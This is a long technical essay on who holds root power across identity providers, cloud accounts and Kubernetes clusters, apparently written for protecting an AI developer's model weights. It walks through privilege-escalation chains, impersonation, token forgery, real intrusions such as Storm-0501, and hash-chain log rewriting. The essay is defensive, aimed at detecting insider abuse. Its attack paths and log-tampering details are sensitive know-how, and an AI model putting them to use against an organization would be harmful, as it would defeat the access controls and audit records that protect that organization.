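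ADSecurity's *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* warns that someone removed from Entra's Global Administrator role keeps their elevated access in Azure until somebody removes it separately. The same happens when a temporary assignment expires, so a company that makes an engineer Global Administrator for one hour could leave her with lasting power over every Azure subscription.

Many large companies have separate teams for Entra and Azure to keep the two kinds of power apart. Journey of the Geek's *The “Real” Root Management Group* (2023) points out that this separation can't stop a Global Administrator from elevating their access, and recommends monitoring for it instead.

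Elevated access used to be hard to monitor. ADSecurity warned in 2020 that a Global Administrator could take control of Azure without anyone knowing. Some years later, Microsoft was still telling customers that entries for elevated access appeared only in a separate directory activity log, not in the standard activity logs. Azure's activity logs and Entra's audit logs now both show who elevated their access and when, and the administration website shows how many users have elevated access. Companies can export the Entra entries to an alert system. Songer's *Entra ID Elevated Access to User Access Administrator* provides a ready-made detection rule for one such system, made by Elastic.

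The alert arrives after the Global Administrator has the new power. It helps only if it reaches someone else who can act before the data is gone.

### Google Workspace and Okta

A Google Workspace super admin has final authority over the company's email, files and Google Cloud organization. Google's *Prebuilt administrator roles* lists several powers that only super admins have, including assigning administrator roles, changing other administrators' passwords and restoring deleted users. Only super admins can turn Google's multi-party approval on or off.

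Google guards these accounts against lower administrators more tightly than Microsoft does. According to Google's *Administrator privilege definitions*, only a super admin can change another administrator's settings, so Google has no equivalent of Entra's Privileged Authentication Administrator. This protection wouldn't have blocked the help desk's route to root power at the example company, though, because the pipeline maintainers there have no administrator role in the identity provider.

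Google requires at least one user to be a super admin at all times and recommends two or more, so that one can reset the other's forgotten password. An attacker who takes over either account can reset the password of the other and take it over too.

Okta sells an identity provider that isn't tied to a particular cloud or set of office software. Its super administrators can perform every administrative task, including appointing and removing other administrators. An access token that a super administrator creates for a program gives the program the same permissions, so an auditor counting super administrators should include anyone who can read the token.

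Okta warned in August 2023 that callers had tricked help desks at several US customers into resetting the second login factors of highly privileged users. The intruders then used super administrator accounts to connect another identity provider, which they controlled, and logged in to the companies' applications as other employees. Entra's Global Administrators can also change which identity providers their organization trusts. An intruder who adds one can still log in after passwords are reset, because the organization's system continues to accept logins from that provider.

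### Kubernetes: cluster-admin and system:masters

Kubernetes has an ordinary role called cluster-admin, which permits every action on every resource in the cluster. An administrator gives the role to a person, group or program by creating a binding, a record that connects them to it. Another administrator can take the role away by deleting the binding.

Kubernetes also has a group called system:masters, whose unrestricted access comes from the server's own code rather than from any role. Aqua Security's *Improving Your Kubernetes Authorization* demonstrates this on a test cluster by deleting the roles that could have given a member access, after which the member still had full rights. A separate authorization service can't restrict the group either, because Kubernetes never sends it the group's requests. Admission control still checks members' changes, but members can delete most of the checks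 a company has added there.

The group is hardest to control when its members log in with client certificates. A client certificate is a signed file that contains the user's name and groups. The server checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the certificate hasn't expired. Kubernetes cannot revoke a certificate before it expires.

For most users, an administrator can get around this by deleting the bindings that give the user permissions. The certificate still works as a login, but the user can't do anything with it. A certificate in system:masters doesn't depend on bindings, so deleting them has no effect. The company has to wait for the certificate to expire or make the cluster stop trusting the authority that signed it, which also invalidates every other certificate from that authority.

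Tenable's *5.1.7 Avoid use of system:masters group* accepts use of the group only where strictly necessary, such as during cluster setup, before the ordinary access rules work. For years, though, the common setup tool kubeadm put a certificate from this group in admin.conf, the file that new administrators found first. Anyone who copied the file had root power over the cluster until the certificate expired, by default a year after it was issued.

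Kubernetes 1.29 split admin.conf into two files. The certificate in admin.conf now belongs to an ordinary group with the cluster-admin role, so an administrator can revoke its privileges. The certificate in the second file, super-admin.conf, still belongs to system:masters and is meant for repairing a cluster whose access rules have broken. The split grew out of a 2021 request from the security specialist who blogs as raesene. Raesene noticed it when a colleague's new cluster refused a request made with admin.conf, which would have been impossible before the change.

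The split makes everyday administration safer, but anyone who can read super-admin.conf still has power that no access rule can remove. Companies that monitored access to admin.conf now have to monitor the new file too.

#### Granting more than one has

Kubernetes stops most users from giving themselves power by editing the rules. Its documentation describes two checks:

- A user can create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, over at least the same part of the cluster.
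- A user can create a binding to a role only if they already have every permission in that role, again over at least the same part.

Suppose a team lead at the example company manages the roles in one partition but can't read the passwords stored there. The first check stops her from writing a role that can read them. The second stops her from assigning an existing role that can read them to herself or a colleague.

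A permission called "escalate" overrides the first check, and one called "bind" overrides the second. Someone who can edit roles across the whole cluster and has "escalate" can add every permission to a role they already hold. Someone who can create bindings across the cluster and has "bind" for the cluster-admin role can assign themselves that role. Both people effectively have root power. Permission to impersonate other users can have the same effect if it lets someone act as a more powerful user.

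The checks apply only to changes in the rules. Programs in a cluster run under their own accounts, and a user who can start a program in a partition can choose any of the program accounts there. If one of those accounts can read the stored passwords, the team lead can run a program under it that reads them, and an audit that covered only "escalate" and "bind" would not show that she can do this.

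### From the identity provider to the cluster

Suppose one of the example company's four identity super-administrators wants to read the weights a training program is using. She has no AWS role or cluster account.

She adds herself to the group of engineers who administer the AWS account where the cluster runs. The identity provider then issues her a token that lists her as a member, and AWS accepts it. If the company uses Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, she can use her new AWS permissions to give herself cluster-admin. If it runs Kubernetes itself on rented machines, she controls those machines and can copy the cluster's signing key from their disks. Either way, she has full control of the cluster and can read whatever the training program can read.

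Every system along the way works as its designers intended, since each is meant to accept the previous one's decisions about who is who.

The chain can also start below the identity provider. Many companies still run Active Directory, Microsoft's older directory for office networks, and copy its accounts and passwords into Entra. If a Global Administrator's account is one of the copies, whoever controls Active Directory can set that account's password.

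### An attack through a Global Administrator account

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack in which a criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 followed this route. The victim was an unnamed large enterprise whose subsidiaries had their own Active Directory networks and several Entra tenants.

The intruders already controlled one of the office networks. They tried to log in to the first tenant as several privileged users but failed because it required a second login factor. They then moved through the connected office networks to a second tenant, where they found a Global Administrator account that belonged to no person, had no second factor and got its password from Active Directory. Controlling the office network was enough to let them take over the account, but another rule delayed them until they found a company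 machine that the tenant trusted.

As Global Administrator, the attackers added their own domain as a trusted source of logins, which let them impersonate almost any user. They elevated their access to Azure and made themselves Owner of all the subscriptions they could reach. Then they copied the company's stored data, deleted as much of it as they could along with its backups, and demanded a ransom through an employee's compromised Microsoft Teams account.

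Some deletions failed at first because the company had put locks on resources and had protected some files with immutability policies, a form of write-once storage. The intruders removed many of these protections, but some of the immutability policies held. Those policies may have been locked, since Azure lets administrators delete an immutability policy only until somebody locks it.

They tried to make the surviving files unreadable by encrypting them with a new key and then deleting the key. Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so a customer can recover them. The protections that worked were the ones an Owner's permissions couldn't override. Relying on such protections without testing them would be a mistake, since the company presumably thought its other locks would work too.

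#### The Stryker attack

The attack on the medical technology company Stryker on March 11, 2026 did more visible damage, but the public evidence about the accounts involved is weaker. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the intruders erased thousands of devices using Microsoft Intune, which manages employees' computers and phones. Manufacturing, ordering and shipping stopped or slowed. MedTech Dive reports that the attack hurt first-quarter results, though Stryker gave no figure for the lost sales.

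The security company SOCRadar relays reports that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new Global Administrator and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, but adds that Stryker hasn't confirmed this sequence. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) doesn't name any administrator account. Stryker at first said there was no sign of malware, then reported on March 23 that the intruders had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity.

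Intune has its own administrator role that can wipe devices, so doing this doesn't require a Global Administrator. The attack is therefore good evidence of the damage possible through device management, but only suggestive about the Global Administrator role. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, responded by urging companies to require a second administrator's approval for device wipes and changes to administrative roles.

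### Separations that break the chain

A company can make one system stop accepting another's decisions about who is who. Somebody then has to make those decisions separately.

| Separation | What it prevents | Who holds the new top role |
|---|---|---|
| Global Administrator accounts that exist only in Entra | Taking over Entra from the office network | Nobody new, since Entra's existing top administrators manage these logins |
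| Cluster logins that use only the cluster's own certificates | Logging in to the cluster through the identity provider | Whoever controls the cluster's signing key |
| A second identity provider for the most sensitive systems | Reaching those systems from the main identity provider | The second provider's super-administrators |
| A separate cloud tenant for those systems | Reaching them with the main tenant's top role | The new tenant's Global Administrators |

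The first separation takes little effort, Microsoft recommends it, and it would have closed the route that Storm-0501 used. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) describes a related protection, planned for June 2026, that prevents a new Active Directory account from being linked to an existing cloud account with a privileged role. That wouldn't have stopped Storm-0501, because the account it took over was already linked.

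Local certificates provide weaker separation than they appear to. They stop the identity provider's super-administrators from logging in to the cluster directly, but anyone who administers the underlying cloud account can still access the machines. They also make it harder to remove someone's access. Disabling a dismissed engineer's central login leaves her certificate working, so an administrator must also remember to delete her bindings.

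A second identity provider or tenant is more useful, as long as it shares nothing important with the first. Storm-0501's victim had separate tenants, but the intruders crossed between them because the underlying office networks trusted each other. A shared help desk, deployment pipeline or set of administrators' laptops could connect two identity providers in the same way.

Stryker reported that its products on AWS and Google Cloud kept working and said those systems were architecturally independent of the ones attacked. But one of the AWS products used Entra for its logins. The attackers may not have tried to reach that product, so the fact that it kept working is only weak evidence that the separation would have stopped them.

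If the example company moved its cluster and the underlying cloud account to a second identity provider with two new super-administrators, six people instead of four would have root power over some part of its systems. None of the six, acting alone, could reach both the office systems and the cluster unless the company had overlooked a connection between the two.

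## Acting under another user's name

After the Storm-0501 intruders added their own domain as a trusted source of logins, they could act as almost any user. Log entries from that kind of access carry the user's name, because a system records the identity it accepted and has no way to detect who is actually using it. The entries can therefore mislead an investigator even if nobody alters them.

A log can therefore have integrity and still attribute actions to the wrong principal. It has integrity if nobody has changed, removed or inserted entries since the system wrote them. An entry attributes an action correctly if the principal it names belongs to whoever caused the action. Cryptographic protection helps with integrity, but it does not show whether the system recorded the right principal.

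There are four main ways to act under another name, and they leave different evidence.

| Method | Who can use it | What the log of the action shows | Which record reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared impersonation in Kubernetes | Anyone with the "impersonate" permission | Both names | The same entry, plus the login record of the account that made the request |
| Domain-wide delegation in Google Workspace | Whoever holds an authorized program's key | The user's name, sometimes with the program's ID | The log of who authorized the program, and records of who could read its key |
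| Resetting a login | Help-desk staff and administrators | An ordinary login by the user | The identity provider's entry for the reset |
| Signing a false token | Whoever can use the identity provider's signing key | Ordinary access by the user | The identity provider's list of issued tokens, which has no matching entry |

### Impersonation that the log declares

Kubernetes lets an administrator openly act as another user, for example to check whether a new rule blocks that user. According to Kubernetes' *User Impersonation*, the server first authenticates the administrator under their own name and checks that they have permission to impersonate. It then substitutes the other user's name and allows or denies the request based on that user's permissions. In the documentation's example, a user named clark tries to take a machine out of service but is denied permission. The command succeeds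 when he repeats it as superman, in the group system:masters.

The log entry has one field for the account that made the request and another for the user it impersonated. Elastic's detection rule *Kubernetes API Request Impersonating Privileged Identity* tells investigators to compare the two. An innocent user would probably be blamed only if someone read just one of the fields or copied just one into another system.

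The ordinary "impersonate" permission in Kubernetes can't be limited to particular actions. A support program that can impersonate Jane can do everything Jane can do, anywhere in the cluster. Version 1.36 has a narrower form, still in beta but on by default, that could let the program act as Jane only to list the pods in one partition. If a request fails the narrow check, however, the server still checks for the older permission, so the narrow rule limits the program only if the company also deletes the broad permission.

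### Programs that can act for everyone

Domain-wide delegation lets Google Workspace administrators authorize a program to use employees' data without asking each employee. The program uses a key to get tokens in employees' names. Administrators choose which kinds of data the program can use, but the delegation covers every user. If the delegation includes managing user accounts, anyone with the key can manage them as a super admin and therefore has root power.

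Google's *Expanding multi-party-approvals to domain-wide-delegation actions* (2024) describes an optional rule, off by default, that requires a super admin to approve another administrator's changes to a delegation. The rule doesn't cover later use of the key. If the example company authorized an archiving program two years ago, an engineer who finds its key today can read the chief executive's mail without anyone's approval. The administrators' log would show who authorized the program but wouldn't help identify the engineer. An investigator would need to know who had access to the key and where the requests came from.

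In a related arrangement, Microsoft 365, which includes Microsoft's email and file storage, can let a program read every employee's data while acting under its own name. ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that copies customers' Microsoft 365 data, had this access when intruders obtained its credential in October 2026. Decipher's *Ongoing Microsoft 365 Campaign Abuses ConnectWise App* (2026) places the credential within the vendor's infrastructure, so customers could not have protected it, and their rules about passwords and second login factors did not apply.

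The intruders' requests appeared in the customers' logs under the name of the backup program, which the customers expected to see there. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) reports that the program's requests normally came from private addresses inside Azure, but the intruders' requests came from a hosting company. The security firm Huntress also noticed that the intruders moved from one tenant to the next every few seconds, which suggested a script working through a list.

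Counts of the affected tenants differ. Huntress had confirmed sign-ins at 162 of its partners and customers by October 16, and The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026) reported 173 a day later. By November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) put the total at nearly 1,000. According to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), Microsoft said the attackers reached more than 2,250 tenants but did not say how many they compromised. The figure of 173 is best read as an early minimum.

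In one tenant, another ConnectWise program took about five minutes to give itself the Global Administrator role and add new credentials to two other programs, one of them Huntress's security tool. The log entries for these changes had no network address and came two and a half hours before the first sign-ins from the hosting company, so Huntress did not assume that the same people were responsible. In the one log it examined closely, Huntress found no sign that anyone had opened mail or files. But reading the directory leaves no log entry, as IntelFusions notes, so a clean log was weak evidence that the intruders had taken nothing.

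Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, and describes how the group used AI agents to speed up the work. *AI, Scripts, Operator* reports that Huntress' data is consistent with this, with a human operator steering scripted tools. The customers' logs would have shown the same backup program whether a person or an AI agent made the requests.

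Stopping such access also takes different steps from stopping the use of a stolen employee account. A customer has to disable the program, and tokens it already has can keep working for up to 90 minutes, according to an analysis that The Hacker News quotes. Ending employees' sessions has no effect, because the intruder isn't using them.

### Resetting someone's login

When an administrator resets an engineer's login and uses it, the identity provider issues a genuine token and AWS logs the engineer's name. The useful evidence is the reset, which the identity provider should have logged under the administrator's account. Unless she is on holiday, the engineer may also notice that her old password no longer works.

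Many companies also let employees reset their own passwords after confirming who they are, often by phone. If an intruder abuses this process, the log entry for the reset may name the victim, which weakens the evidence. Hive Pro's *Inside Storm-2949's Cloud Takeover Campaign Targeting Microsoft 365 and Azure* reports that a criminal group used deception to do this and took over the accounts of IT staff and senior leaders. Microsoft's *Storm 2949 turned compromised identity into cloud wide breach* (2026) warns that intruders with such accounts can work through legitimate administrative features, often leaving fewer signs than a conventional break-in. An investigator would have to look for an unfamiliar phone number, device or network address.

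### Signing tokens with the provider's own key

AWS accepts any token with the identity provider's signature, so someone who can use the signing key can create a token in any employee's name and present it directly to AWS. They need no password or second factor, and the identity provider records no login because none took place.

Intruders acted under other users' names in the 2020 campaign known for its use of SolarWinds' Orion, a program for managing networks. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021) reports that the US government attributes the activity to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intruders targeted Active Directory Federation Services, which companies run in their own networks to confirm employees' identities to outside systems. Redmondmag's *CISA Points to APT Attack Methods Besides 'Solorigate' that Affected Microsoft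 365* (2021) reports that they got into Microsoft's cloud and bypassed multi-factor login by forging tokens.

A company could not rule out an intrusion just by checking its copy of Orion. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector* describes investigations of similar token abuse at organizations where nobody had identified an affected copy.

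In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to sign tokens and read email at 22 organizations, affecting more than 500 people, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*. US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was one of them. The key dated from 2016 and should have been retired long before the attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack on Exchange* reports that the key, combined with another flaw, could have given the group access to any account in the world.

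ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* dates the discovery to June 15, 2023, when the US State Department detected suspicious email activity. The mailbox activity revealed the intrusion because the tokens had passed Microsoft's checks. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called the company's security culture inadequate.

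#### A flaw that exposed other companies' administrators

A flaw in how a provider checks tokens can have the same effect as a stolen key. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) describes such a flaw, which he found in Entra. Microsoft's services used undocumented "Actor tokens" to act for users in other services. A service that had such a token could attach any user's name, and that part did not need a signature.

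An older Microsoft interface for managing Entra also failed to check that the token and the named user belonged to the same customer. Mollema could use a token from his own test tenant to act as a Global Administrator in another tenant. He tried this only in tenants he was allowed to test, but he believed it would have worked in every Entra tenant except probably those in separate national clouds. No setting could have protected a customer, because these tokens bypassed the access rules that customers configure.

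Microsoft kept no log of issuing Actor tokens, and the older interface did not log reads, so an intruder could have copied a company's list of users, roles and settings without leaving a trace. Changes usually did produce a log entry, which paired the login name of the impersonated administrator with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, its email system. To anyone who didn't know to look for this mismatch, the entry would have looked like an administrator's ordinary work. Mollema published a search for it.

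Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by July 17. Microsoft disclosed it in September as CVE-2025-55241, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The company found no sign of abuse in its internal data, which is some reassurance, but customers can't check this themselves where reads left no log entry. Microsoft told customers in its notice that they did not need to do anything, and SecurityWeek criticized the notice for disguising how serious the danger had been.

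If the example company used Entra, this flaw would have let a stranger act as any of its four super-administrators, even if the company had protected their accounts perfectly.

### Defences and what they miss

A company can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. Intruders then can't copy the key and use it for years. If they control the server connected to the device, they can still use the device to sign a false token, because it can't check whether a login took place. But they have to keep that access, and each request gives the company another chance to notice them. A hardware security module would not have stopped the Actor token attack, because the false name in that attack needed no signature.

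Replacing keys regularly limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. The 2016 key would have been useless in 2023 if Microsoft had stopped accepting it.

Binding a token to a device protects against token theft. The engineer's laptop holds its own secret key and must prove that it has the key each time it uses the token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. However, an administrator who resets her login may be able to register a new device in her name, and someone who can sign tokens can bind a forged one to their own laptop.

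Some tokens name both a subject, whose permissions apply, and an actor, who is using them, so other systems get the information that Kubernetes puts in its log. This works well for support staff and programs that openly act for users, provided every system along the way logs both names. It does little against forgery, because a forger can leave out the actor or name someone else.

Forgery is easier to catch by comparing the tokens that the identity provider issued with the tokens that other systems accepted. If each token has a serial number, the suspicious ones are

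U \ I

where U is the set of serial numbers used, I is the set issued, and \ means everything in U that is not in I. Suppose the example company's identity provider issues 3,000 tokens in a day and AWS accepts 2,400 of them, plus one whose serial number is not on the provider's list. That token is either a forgery or evidence of a gap in the provider's log.

The comparison needs complete records on both sides, and often nobody has them. Microsoft did not log Actor tokens when it issued them, so there was no list to compare. When a cloud company runs the identity provider, its customers may have to rely on that company for the list of issued tokens. The comparison also can't detect a reset login or a stolen token, because the identity provider did issue the token in both cases.

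### Framing a colleague for copying weights

Suppose one of the example company's four super-administrators copies the model weights and wants the engineer who normally reads them to take the blame. The AWS log entry, which nobody has altered, lists the engineer as having copied the files at 2:10 a.m. using her usual role.

If the administrator reset the engineer's login, the identity provider's log should show his account doing so shortly before the weights were copied, followed by a new hardware key and a login from a device she had never used. The investigator can establish that the login relied on the new credentials and that his account made them possible. This doesn't prove that he copied the weights. A thief might have been using his account, or the engineer might have asked for the reset, saying that she had lost her key, and then copied the files herself. Finding a support ticket,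 a recording of her call, or the new device could help settle who did it.

If someone forged a token, AWS accepted a serial number that the identity provider never issued. Assuming the provider's log is complete, the absence of that number from the log is strong evidence in the engineer's favour, because she has no access to the signing key. The investigator can narrow the suspects to those who could use the key, but needs other records, such as the signing server's log of who was connected at the time, to tell which of them did it.

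Impersonation is hardest to investigate when it involves no false login. At many companies, administrators can run commands remotely on employees' laptops. An administrator could wait until an engineer had logged in and then copy the model weights from her machine. The token would be genuine, and the device and network address would be the ones she always uses. Binding tokens to devices would make her look guiltier, because the device's serial number would also match.

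The laptop's management system might have logged the remote command, and the entry should name the administrator's account. Records of where the files went might also help, particularly if only one of the two could access the destination. In Nickolas Sharp's case, an internet outage at his home briefly exposed his real network address while he was copying his employer's data. Without evidence like this, the investigator could tell that the engineer's account and laptop were used to copy the weights, but not whether she or the administrator was responsible.

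The administrator might also be able to delete the log entries for the reset or the remote command, or he might offer to help with the investigation, as Sharp did. The company therefore needs copies of those entries that he can't change, and an investigator who isn't one of the four super-administrators.

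## Logs that administrators cannot silently change

To find out who used the engineer's account to copy the weights, an investigator needs three things from the identity provider's log:

- Immutability: nobody can change or delete an entry.
- Tamper evidence: the investigator can tell if somebody has changed or deleted one.
- Completeness: every relevant event produced an entry in the first place.

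A log can have any of these properties without the others. Write-once storage preserves whatever reaches it, including a log that an administrator has already edited. A tamper-evident log may reveal that an entry is missing without helping anyone recover it. Neither helps with an event that the system never logged or an entry that named the wrong person from the start.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different messages that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on all the entries before it:

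hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, mᵢ is the new message, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and ‖ joins the two end to end.

Suppose the identity provider's log for the night of the theft has four entries. The table shortens the hashes to four characters.

| Time | Entry | Original hash | Hash after a full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:52 | An administrator resets the engineer's login | a41f | 90be |
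| 1:58 | The engineer's account registers a new hardware key | 7c09 | 1d73 |
| 2:04 | The engineer's account logs in from a new laptop | e3b2 | b85a |
| 2:09 | The identity provider issues a token for AWS | 58d6 | 4f21 |

The administrator edits the 1:52 entry so that it names a colleague. The entry no longer matches its hash, a41f. If he replaces that with the correct new hash, 90be, the 1:58 entry no longer matches its own hash, which was computed using a41f. To hide the edit, he has to recompute every hash from there to the end of the log.

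He can do that if he can write to the whole log. A computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds, and the new chain will pass every internal check. The only sign of the change is that the last hash is now 4f21, and only someone who knows it used to be 58d6 can recognize that.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, describes this weakness in its own software. The same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it, so they could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. They could also delete the latest entries, because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain. To catch both, someone outside their control has to keep a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries.

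The administrator can still change anything logged since the company last sent out a hash. If the company sends one every hour, the 2:00 hash covers the reset and the new hardware key, so he has eight minutes to hide the reset. He has until 3:00 to rewrite the log entries for the login and the token. Sending a hash every minute would leave him much less time and add very little data, since each hash is only 32 bytes.

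### Keys that change after every entry

A company can also protect entries with a secret key. The logging machine uses the key to compute a tag for each entry, and nobody without the key can produce a valid tag for an altered one. An intruder who takes over the machine would normally find the key there, however. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way around this, which works roughly as follows:

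1. An auditor chooses a starting key, K₀, keeps a copy and installs it on the logging machine.
2. The machine uses K₀ to tag the first entry.
3. It computes the next key, K₁ = H(K₀), and erases K₀.
4. It repeats this for every later entry.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds K₅₀₀. They can use it to tag false entries from then on, but they can't run the hash function backwards to get K₄₉₉. The auditor can derive every key from K₀, so they will notice if anyone has altered an older entry. Schneier and Kelsey's method also encrypts the entries, so the intruder can't read what the machine logged before the break-in.

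Kelsey later cautioned that the method works only if the logging machine can be trusted when it writes the entries (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*). This is a more serious problem with insiders than with intruders, because a super-administrator who runs the machine from the start may be able to copy K₀, calculate all the later keys and forge any entry. To prevent this, the auditor would need to install the key in a device that the administrators can't read.

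Recent research still concentrates on attackers who gain root access later. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system designed to protect logs from an attacker who starts without root access to a machine and then gains it. The attack produces log entries, and Nitro uses a key to tag each one, then overwrites the key before the attacker has full control. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the machine's secrets before then, so their design doesn't cover a dishonest administrator who had root access all along.

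Nitro also addresses deletion from the end of the log. One earlier system stored every tag in readable form beside its entry, so an intruder could delete recent entries and restore an older tag to make the log appear to end there. Nitro keeps a running tag for the whole log in memory and encrypts any copy it writes to storage.

A logging system that is too slow can also lose entries. In Zhao and colleagues' stress tests, other logging systems lost between 31 and 98 percent of entries, while Nitro lost almost none. The losses came from overload, which an attacker might be able to cause on purpose. If a system drops an event before tagging it, an auditor cannot tell from the tags that anything is missing.

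Some other systems use special hardware to send each event to storage that can't be rewritten, and make the machine wait until the event arrives. This prevents anyone from altering an entry on its way to storage, but Zhao and colleagues consider the approach too slow and too dependent on unusual equipment for general use in the cloud.

Yavuz, Ning and Reiter point out that shared keys also prevent the public from verifying logs, since checking a tag takes the same secret as making one. Digital signatures solve this because anyone can check them with a public key, but they require more computation.

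### History trees

Checking a long hash chain is slow. To confirm that one early entry belongs to a chain of a million, a reader may have to recompute nearly a million hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes the history tree, which makes such checks much faster and is designed for log servers that may be dishonest.

A history tree is a kind of Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the structure with a log of four records, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The server hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the tree head. Changing any record changes every hash above it, including the head.

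An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the log. To prove that the third record is there, the server supplies d and ab. The reader hashes the record to get c, combines it with d to get cd, and combines ab with cd. If the result matches the tree head she already trusts, she knows the record is in the log without having to see the other three.

The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree, and the number of levels grows slowly:

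number of hashes ≈ log₂(number of entries)

Twenty levels are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log to two million adds one more hash.

A consistency proof shows that the server has only added to the log since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor kept the tree head from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old head should be the hash of the new tree's left half. The server supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor combines it with her old head. If the result matches the new head, the first four entries are unchanged. Other log sizes can need more hashes, but only about 20 for a million entries.

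Crosby and Wallach designed the tree with powerful insiders in mind, and assumed that nobody would know when a log server could no longer be trusted. Their prototype could handle more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second, which would be more than enough for the example company's login resets. But the proofs can expose tampering only if somebody requests them.

Google distinguishes checks light enough for every user to run from full audits, which require downloading the whole log. It expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do the full audits. The engineer could confirm that the log contains her login without downloading the whole log, but someone has to read the entries to find a suspicious reset that nobody has mentioned to her.

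### Witnesses outside the company

A dishonest server can pass all these tests by keeping two trees. It shows the investigator a history without the 1:52 reset and shows everyone else the real one. Each tree is consistent with its own past, so no one sees a problem until the investigator compares tree heads with someone else.

An external witness makes that comparison routine. Each time the log grows, the server sends the witness a new tree head and a consistency proof. The witness checks that the new tree extends the last one it signed, then signs the new head. Readers accept only tree heads signed by enough witnesses. The witness receives only hashes, so a company can use a witness without revealing what its employees do.

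Suppose the example company appoints five witnesses, and readers require three signatures. To show two conflicting histories, the server needs three signatures on each. Any two groups of three witnesses share at least one member, so at least one witness would have to sign both histories. If readers require four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both. The company has to choose witnesses whom the administrators can't pressure, so five employees of the same security team would add little protection.

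Certificate Transparency uses public logs in a similar way to expose false website certificates. An authority issues a certificate to vouch that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and a false one could let a criminal impersonate a bank. When someone submits a certificate to a log, the log's operator returns a signed promise to include it within a set time. Browsers can require that promise, and independent monitors inspect the logs. If two monitors find that an operator signed conflicting tree heads, the signatures prove the operator broke the rules. But monitors could miss a split history if they never compare tree heads.

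The system works partly because website owners have a reason to look for certificates they didn't request. Nobody outside an AI developer has a similar reason to look for an unexpected login reset, and most outsiders couldn't tell if one was suspicious. A witness who sees only hashes can prevent the company from rewriting its log, but someone still has to read the log's contents. That person could be an outside evaluator working inside the company.

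### Write-once storage

With tamper evidence, the example company could detect that the reset entry was gone, but that wouldn't restore it. S3 Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's main file-storage service, can prevent the deletion. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two time-limited modes and a legal hold, which lasts until somebody removes it.

| Protection | Who can remove it early |
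|---|---|
| Governance mode | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
| Compliance mode | No user in the account, including the root user |
| Legal hold | Anyone with permission to place or remove holds |

Governance mode prevents accidents but not misuse by super-administrators, who can give themselves the bypass permission. They may not notice they are using it, because AWS's web console requests the bypass by default whenever someone deletes a file.

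In compliance mode, nobody can shorten the retention period or switch to the weaker mode. An administrator with ordinary deletion rights can still add a marker that makes a file appear deleted, or upload a new version under the same name. The locked version still exists, but an investigator has to know to look for it.

According to AWS, the only way to delete a file locked in compliance mode early is to delete the AWS account that contains it. At the example company, an administrator in the management account could close the log archive's account. Colleagues would probably notice, and AWS normally lets customers reopen a closed account within 90 days. Keeping a second copy of the logs in an account that belongs to another organization would be safer.

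The lock also protects only files that reach the storage. An administrator can change the bucket's default settings so that new logs are stored unlocked, or wait for the retention period to expire. If the company encrypts its logs with its own key, destroying the key makes them unreadable even though the files remain. The Storm-0501 intruders tried to do this to their victim's files.

Azure's equivalent is a locked immutability policy. Google Cloud has Bucket Lock, which sets a minimum retention period for a bucket's files. Once administrators lock the period, they can lengthen it but not shorten it. Google also keeps a log of administrative changes for 400 days, and customers can't turn it off.

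### CloudTrail's signed digests

CloudTrail is AWS's service for logging activity in an account. A customer can have it deliver log files to a storage bucket and turn on validation, which adds an hourly digest. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and hashes of the log files from the past hour, along with the signature of the previous digest, which links the digests in a chain.

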